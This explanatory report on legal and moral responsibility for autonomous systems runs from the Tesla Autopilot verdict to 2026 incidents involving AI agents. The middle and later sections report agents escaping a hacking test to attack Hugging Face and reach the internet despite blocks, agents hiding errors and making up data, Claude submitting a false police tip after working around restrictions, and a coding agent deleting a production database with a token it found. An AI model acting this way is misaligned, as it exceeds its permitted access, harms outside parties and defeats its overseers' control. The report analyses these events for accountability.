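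There was little evidence that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded she had no study showing that users found it confusing. McGee's testimony was more useful to the plaintiffs. He knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom saw no contradiction in this, since a captain can be responsible for the ship and still trust the first mate to avoid the rocks.

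### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and told the police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He had driven through this junction dozens of times and had always braked for the sign himself. He agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that McGee might also have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

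After the verdict, Tesla (2025) set out the rest of its case in a motion asking Bloom to overturn it. It argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. At the time, carmakers designed emergency braking to stop a car from rear-ending another vehicle in its lane, because a car that brakes for everything beside the road will also brake for things that aren't there. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of that year, and none avoided the collision. The car had detected the objects in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features but cannot brake or steer.

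This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker one to the other claims about the design, because a geofence or a week-long ban would have taken effect long before McGee dropped his phone.

Tesla argued against geofencing on the grounds that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted where drivers could use it. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla's system did not. On this argument, if the Model S was defective for lacking geofencing, so was nearly every other model with driver assistance. The objection is serious, and industry guidance at the time did leave it to drivers to decide when to use such systems. But Tesla had itself specified in writing where Autosteer should not be used, and the Cadillac showed that a restriction was feasible. Tesla also objected that geofencing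 would have limited the roads on which it could gather data, which risked supporting the plaintiffs' accusation that it put data collection ahead of safety.

Tesla defended its driver monitoring by saying that only four cars at the time used a camera to watch the driver, and that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The second point helps the plaintiffs at least as much, because it means the sensor registered him as engaged while he was searching for a phone on the floor. Tesla also said the car gave five warnings in the final 75 seconds, but according to the facts in Bloom's order, it gave McGee no alert for more than a minute before Autopilot shut off.

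Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. A driver steering for himself at 62 mph in the dark would probably hesitate to reach for the floor, but some drivers do reach, and Cummings admitted that any opinion about what McGee would have done was speculative. Bloom let the jury decide. Under Florida law, a defect need only be a substantial factor in an injury, and the driver's negligence can also be a substantial factor.

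Tesla warned more broadly that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding safety features, because any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. That could happen, but the plaintiffs' complaints about roads and monitoring were that the feature lacked limits, which a company can add without withdrawing the feature.

### The dispute over the crash data

Without video and data from the car itself, the plaintiffs could not have shown that it had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian. They accused Tesla of concealing this material and of preventing the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining it. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla admitted it was wrong not to produce the evidence earlier but said the failure was not deliberate.

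According to Tesla, Bloom found before the trial that the company had not acted in bad faith and that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered. Three witnesses still testified solely about the matter. Bloom then ruled that the jury could not use it to decide on punishment, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings, who was not in the jury room, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla partly for something Bloom had ruled it could not consider when deciding on punishment.

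### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the legal services firm Expert Institute. These *compensatory damages*, meant to make up for a loss, came to $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of this, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

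The percentage applies only to the compensation because both parties caused the same loss and each pays for its share. McGee's share came to $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, and they cannot collect the difference from Tesla. The punitive damages were not divided because they exist to punish a defendant for its own conduct and to deter others, and the jury was punishing only Tesla.

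A Florida jury can award punitive damages only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a higher standard than for compensation. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains that the jurors also had to consider Tesla's wealth and could not award a sum that would ruin it. Tesla was worth about a trillion dollars at the time, so $200 million was around 0.02% of its value.

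Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages measure each party's share of the fault for one crash, while punitive damages depend on how recklessly the company behaved. A company could bear a small share of the fault for a crash and still have ignored a danger it knew about, though whether Tesla did so is a separate and harder question.

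It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. If McGee had sued, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

### The appeal

In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

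Tesla disputes the amount as well as its liability. It says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. The two sides also disagree about what their pretrial agreement on punitive damages means. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025) gives Tesla's figure for the total as $172 million. The plaintiffs say that the multiple applies to all the compensatory damages, which were $129 million. Three times that is $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages would stand on their reading. The table shows what Tesla would pay under the verdict and under the arguments in its motion.

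| Outcome | Compensation ($ million) | Punitive damages ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages, and total compensation cut to $69 million | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |

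Only the last two would cost Tesla less than the $60 million for which the plaintiffs had offered to settle.

The punitive award looks the most vulnerable. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled in another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom declined to follow that ruling. She had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that another manufacturer had avoided it. Tesla replies that the court in *Banner* had much the same evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award.

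### What the verdict means for a design decision

A Tesla engineer could not learn from the verdict what to change. The jury heard that the car lacked a geofence, monitored drivers poorly, failed to brake and came with inadequate warnings, but the verdict does not show which of these claims the jury accepted, as Tesla complains in its motion. The division of fault into 33% and 67% is no more precise, because another jury could have heard the same evidence and settled on 20% or 50%, and no calculation would have shown it to be wrong.

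The jury also did not decide whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall. It heard about one crash in detail and others in outline, but a trial is a poor way to count the crashes that lane-keeping prevented. Tesla concludes that engineers and regulators should judge such designs, but its failure to answer the NTSB in 2017 makes that argument less persuasive.

Unless the appeal court reverses it, the verdict establishes that a company can be liable even when the driver admits to being reckless. The jury accepted that McGee was mostly to blame and still held Tesla liable for what it had built or failed to say. The same may not hold for every driver who uses the accelerator. McGee pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way down, and Autopilot kept steering. But the NTSB found that the driver of a Model 3 in a fatal Texas crash had pressed it all the way and overridden Autopilot, according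 to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### The name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department agreed that Tesla had broken the law but reduced the penalty, as it explained in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or face a sales suspension.

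Tesla could comply by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without a human monitoring them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The company protested that no customer had come forward to complain, but a driver who trusts a car too much also puts other people at risk, and neither Benavides nor Angulo was a customer. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

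Investors who sued over similar marketing lost. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that Musk had claimed only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. The court also noted that Tesla had told people the system needed a fully attentive driver.

Tesla had already recalled cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after the federal road safety regulator found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Cummings thought McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot before the crash if the recall's changes had been in place. The recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for. The regulator later counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix, and opened another investigation into whether the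 fix was adequate.

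## OpenAI's test agents in 2026: warnings from staff and attacks on outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well AI models could hack software. The models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to hack a real company. In the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, the person in the driver's seat took most of the blame. OpenAI's test had nobody in that position, so any blame belongs to the people who set up the test, kept it running or dismissed warnings about it.

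Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and said the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

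### What people at OpenAI knew before the attack

The table draws on OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing continue |
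| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test whose agents are using the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage find that agents have taken over a shared software service | Takes the service offline, revokes the agents' access and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | | Restarts the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the attack on Hugging Face | Tests continue |
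| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the announcement | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads back to the tests | Begins to stop them |
| 20 July | OpenAI matches its evidence with Hugging Face's | Informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Tells the public |
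| 25 July | | Stops all training and use of the model chiefly involved |

More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. But the late-May team and the June responders had each seen an agent use it. This is a very simple case of the problem of many hands, because the people making the decisions lacked knowledge that others in the company had.

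The advice of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks, because the agents were taking a hacking test, which would produce roughly this kind of suspicious network activity. Someone on call who had not heard about the late-May sightings might reasonably have concluded that the test was working as intended. OpenAI has not publicly named or blamed the people on call, so they have not become a moral crumple zone.

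The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could take over a service they were only supposed to download software from. It blocked the flaws it had found, told the service's maker about them, and resumed testing two days after the outage. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's account does not identify who approved the restart. The company later set clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules in July were not clear enough.

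OpenAI also learned of the attack partly by luck, not by watching its tests. The alert of 19 July went off because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, which they did not need to do to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already found an OpenAI address in their evidence, so the two companies would probably soon have worked out what had happened. But the tests might have run for several more days first.

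### Tests without monitors

Before July, OpenAI had a tool that might have caught all this: *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a program reads the notes a model writes to itself while working on a task and flags signs of trouble. OpenAI used it on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. An employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default.

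OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards because it wanted to know the most that the models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would hide that. This is a reason to switch off filters, but not to go without a monitor that only watches and alerts a human, since that would not have lowered the models' scores. Cost may have played a part. OpenAI now writes that it is investing "significantly more compute resources" in monitoring.

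OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors in place in early July would probably have caught less, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Still, someone reading the agents' notes in early July would have had a good chance of noticing, because some agents wrote plainly that the others were hacking and that they themselves would not join in.

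On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI published lessons from a separate case, in which it had paused an internal model after unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so "pre-deployment testing must be paired with close monitoring". The hacking tests had no such monitoring at the time.

### The two employees' emails

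Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times on 29 September that two employees had warned top executives in emails, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to their article, carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

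The reporters saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warnings. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on anonymous employees, though it fits OpenAI's admission that no monitors were running on the tests in July. Robbie Miller warned Uber's managers only five days before the crash in Tempe, but OpenAI's executives had months to act and could have extended a tool that the company was already using elsewhere.

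The executives' reason does not fit the July tests very well, because the model that did most of the attacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But the executives were writing months earlier, and perhaps about other models.

It is not public who answered the emails. According to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article, employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Two employees also said colleagues had been raising concerns about the security of tests for months, and that the company ignored them or acted very slowly.

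OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He conceded that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research. In 杨's account, he described the company's general approach and did not address the two emails.

Outsiders described similar treatment. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI at first objected to the researchers' testing methods, but Stuckey later apologised and the company paid the researchers $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations and heard nothing until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports as soon as it receives them.

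Some of the complaints predate the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned leaders and the board about lax security, and that some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic (AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026)). Those warnings were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they show little about its tests, but they make it less likely that the answer to the two emails was an isolated lapse.

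Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing the industry and did not give this as his reason for leaving. If he is right, replacing one executive would change little, because the next one would face the same competitors and release dates. OpenAI's spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job".

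### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

No law obliged OpenAI to announce the attack on 21 July. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the attack, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

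OpenAI was less forthcoming about an earlier episode. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a letter to Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that, on the researchers' evidence, OpenAI had known about the wiki by June and had moved to cut off the agents' access. If so, OpenAI had stopped one outside incident without telling anyone, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

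OpenAI responded on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported. It published a reporting framework in mid-September together with six new cases, including agents that hid errors and made up data (The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026)). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI may not have known about all of them at the time, because a review of past activity in September found unauthorised internet use that nobody had noticed.

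An OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company whose agent enters a government health system owes the government a prompt warning even if no harm followed, because only the government can check what the agent saw and decide whether to tell citizens. If OpenAI took months to notice the breach, its monitoring was at fault, and it would be worse if the company noticed earlier and said nothing.

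OpenAI brought in three outside investigators to examine the attack, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They write in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give a longer period, beginning on 26 June, but neither period includes late May.

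Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the model and let it escape also chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They accept that the amount of material and the short time may have justified the limits. The investigators also studied only how the agents behaved, not how managers did, which is a narrower subject than the public might assume. Information about who objected and who overruled them comes from OpenAI's own reports and from employees who talked to journalists. In November OpenAI agreed to host METR and three other groups as outside assessors.

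### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Meta and Google have also disclosed attacks by models under test.

On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude, during tests and internal work, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

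In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip in a murder inquiry can waste detectives' time or, at worst, throw suspicion on an innocent person. Submitting the tip took no hacking skill, so a company cannot prevent such incidents just by monitoring its strongest models or its hacking tests.

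The Philadelphia police and the Australian government made much the same complaint. In both cases, the company was too late in learning or reporting what its agent had done, and the people affected had no way of knowing they were part of a test.

Anthropic's main remedy was to suspend live internet access for all its internal tests. This is simpler than OpenAI's remedies but more restrictive, since many useful tasks involve the web. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, because OpenAI had already cut off internet access in that test and its agents got around the block. Such a ban works only if someone checks that agents are not getting around it.

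### What OpenAI changed and paused

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, use software tools in training or testing. The most severe alerts page security staff and researchers at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default followed on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

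OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause or restart tests. When it reported in August, it was still developing some measures, including tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and a system to end a test if nobody responded to an alert.

OpenAI had made reading a model's notes its main safeguard, but this already limited method became weaker with its next model, whose notes were less informative. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessor, Blumenthal wrote. OpenAI's researchers had also warned about this, according to Fortune (2026). Blumenthal asked why the company had released the model only weeks after the attack.

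OpenAI did slow down in August. It delayed Astra over fears that hackers would misuse it, paused part of the training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. That month an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

In late September, OpenAI admitted that its new protections had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and it paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. This was the clearest sign of change, since executives had told worried employees earlier in the year that the release date came first. By then, however, a senator and several attorneys general were questioning the company, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would make the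 same choice without outside scrutiny.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI presents the attack largely as something new. In the technical report, the company calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Even Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack had surprised her. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 worked together, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. It would be unfair to blame anyone for not predicting that.

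But the risk that a model told to hack, with its safeguards reduced, might hack its way out was reason enough to watch the tests, even for someone who hadn't predicted 1,200 agents. There was plenty of evidence that this could happen. METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers. An OpenAI employee told Booth that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while."

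The way OpenAI ran the tests also made an escape more likely. The hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round obstacles improperly. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit security at technology companies and nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because OpenAI let the models connect to a service for downloading software.

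In OpenAI's defence, accidents look predictable afterwards, and a large company gets many alerts that come to nothing. Staff in late June could not have known which alert would matter. OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post of the same day that they "should have".

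"Should have" seems closer to the truth. Much of the missing knowledge was in OpenAI's own records, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. During its investigation, the company found that other agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, in work unconnected with the July attack. It had not known this because it had not checked, and ignorance does not fully excuse someone who was warned and failed to check.

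That makes the company responsible for the attack, but not every employee in the chain is equally to blame. The team that noticed the agents in late May may have reported it to somebody who did nothing. The on-call staff in June knew part of what was happening and may have had no clear authority to stop the test. The strongest case is against the executives who answered the two emails. If the New York Times reported the exchange accurately, they knew that monitoring was weak, had the power to improve it, and gave a release date as their reason for going ahead.

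### Legal consequences so far

So far, officials have mostly asked questions. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the attack, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime". He gave the company until 24 September to list every similar incident, explain the limits on the outside investigation, and say when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. He also used the letter to promote his bill to require independent audits.

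A criminal case would be difficult because OpenAI's managers did not know about the attack until it was over. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if you do it knowingly.

The emails could matter more in a civil suit. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the psychologist and long-standing AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) predicts that they would be "Exhibit One" and that punitive damages would be high. He is guessing, because nobody has brought such a case. But the emails suggest that OpenAI knew of the danger, and similar evidence about Tesla helped the punitive award in *Benavides* survive.

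Hugging Face responded more mildly. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. In Australia, where the breach involved a public health system, the government was planning a crackdown on AI by November.

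## Laws that say who must pay when an autonomous system does harm

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, its lawyers would rely mostly on rules that courts developed for careless drivers and faulty machines. Under the law of *negligence*, people and companies must take reasonable care and pay for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to. According to a 2025 analysis prepared for the California Legislature, that state's law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Under *product liability*, a product's maker pays for harm caused by a defect in it, often even if the maker was careful. Lawyers call liability without proof of carelessness *strict liability*. Both kinds of claim are harder to prove against an autonomous system, because a victim who cannot see inside the software will struggle to identify the careless decision or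 the defect.

### California's AB 316

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A law known as AB 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small claims case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had given a customer wrong information about fares, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

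*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But AB 316 applies equally to a car, a trading program or a coding agent. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other recognised wrong.

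Defendants also keep most of their usual defences. They can argue that something else caused the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault.

California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing that "the agent did this by itself", but the company may still argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this". For a system that works out its own steps, those two arguments are nearly the same. The foreseeability defence may therefore let a company replace the excuse that it lacked control with the excuse that it lacked knowledge, so a responsibility gap could still appear in a California court.

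Liability will depend largely on how broadly judges describe the harm. A court could ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face together, or only whether it should have foreseen that a hacking test might get out of control. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours victims.

### Software as a product in the EU

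The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) changes what a victim must prove. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. The new directive lists software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

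According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older software can come under them if an update substantially modifies it, because such an update counts as a new release.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, who thought that nobody could justly be held responsible for a machine that had learned something new.

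The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The second is a set of presumptions, each of which the company can try to rebut. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

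These rules would help the woman whose hip the delivery robot broke. She could ask for the test results and the logs from the robot's rounds. If the company refused to provide them, the court would presume that the robot was defective. If the company still controlled the software, it could not escape liability by saying that the robot learned to run along shop fronts only after the sale. She would not have to find out who raised the speed or who ignored the complaints.

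The company would have one defence left that resembles a responsibility gap. It would not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though EU countries may restrict this defence. The ignorance of the robot's own developers would not be enough, so the defence would be unlikely to help a company that never tested its robot near doorways.

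### The deleted database at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command, which also removed the backups that PocketOS's hosting company kept for the database's storage. The founder, Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which says that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

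The agent was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system that developers use for tests, when it ran into a credential problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that the agent found an access token for the hosting company in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The token gave broad powers, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The hosting company later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards.

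Four companies had a part in this.

- Anthropic was the model maker. The agent ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6.
- Cursor was the tool maker. Its software gave the model a task, access to files and the ability to run commands.
- Railway was the hosting company, whose system carried out the deletion and had kept the backups within reach of the same command.
- PocketOS was the deployer. It chose the agent and put it to work where it could find the token.

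Crane puts most of the blame on failures at two heavily marketed vendors. He is a good witness to what happened, but he has a stake in who is blamed because the token was in his own company's files. The "confession" in his title is a list of the safety rules the agent had broken, which it wrote when someone asked it to explain itself. The list is weaker evidence than the word "confession" suggests, because a model can write one afterwards without it being a reliable record of why the model acted. It also doesn't show how the four companies should share the blame.

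If PocketOS sued the other three in California, AB 316 would stop any AI developer or user among them from arguing that the agent acted alone. They would still have other defenses. The tool maker could argue that Railway's system should not have let one command destroy both data and backups. Railway could argue that it received a valid command with a valid token. All three could argue that PocketOS left that token where an agent could read it. If the loss came to $200,000 and a jury put half the fault on PocketOS, it would recover at most $100,000.

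It might well recover less, because contracts for business software often cap what the supplier owes. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property, and they would have to decide whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

AB 316 would also apply to PocketOS. If a car rental business sued PocketOS over a weekend's lost bookings, PocketOS could not blame the agent either, because it "used" the AI. This may be the law's most important effect for small deployers, whose customers know them and have contracts with them but may never have heard of the model maker.

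The EU directive would not help PocketOS, even if it were a European company and the deletion had happened after the new rules took effect. Only *natural persons*, meaning humans rather than companies, can claim compensation. The directive also excludes the loss of any data used for professional purposes, so a self-employed accountant could not claim for her clients' files, even though she is a natural person. The table shows which losses the directive covers when defective software causes them.

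| Loss | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's customer database | No | The claimant is a company, and the data is professional |
| A freelancer's client files | No | The data is professional |
| A family's photographs, with no other copy | Yes | Private data |
| The same photographs, if the family can restore them free of charge | No | No loss to compensate |
| A laptop used for both work and home | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
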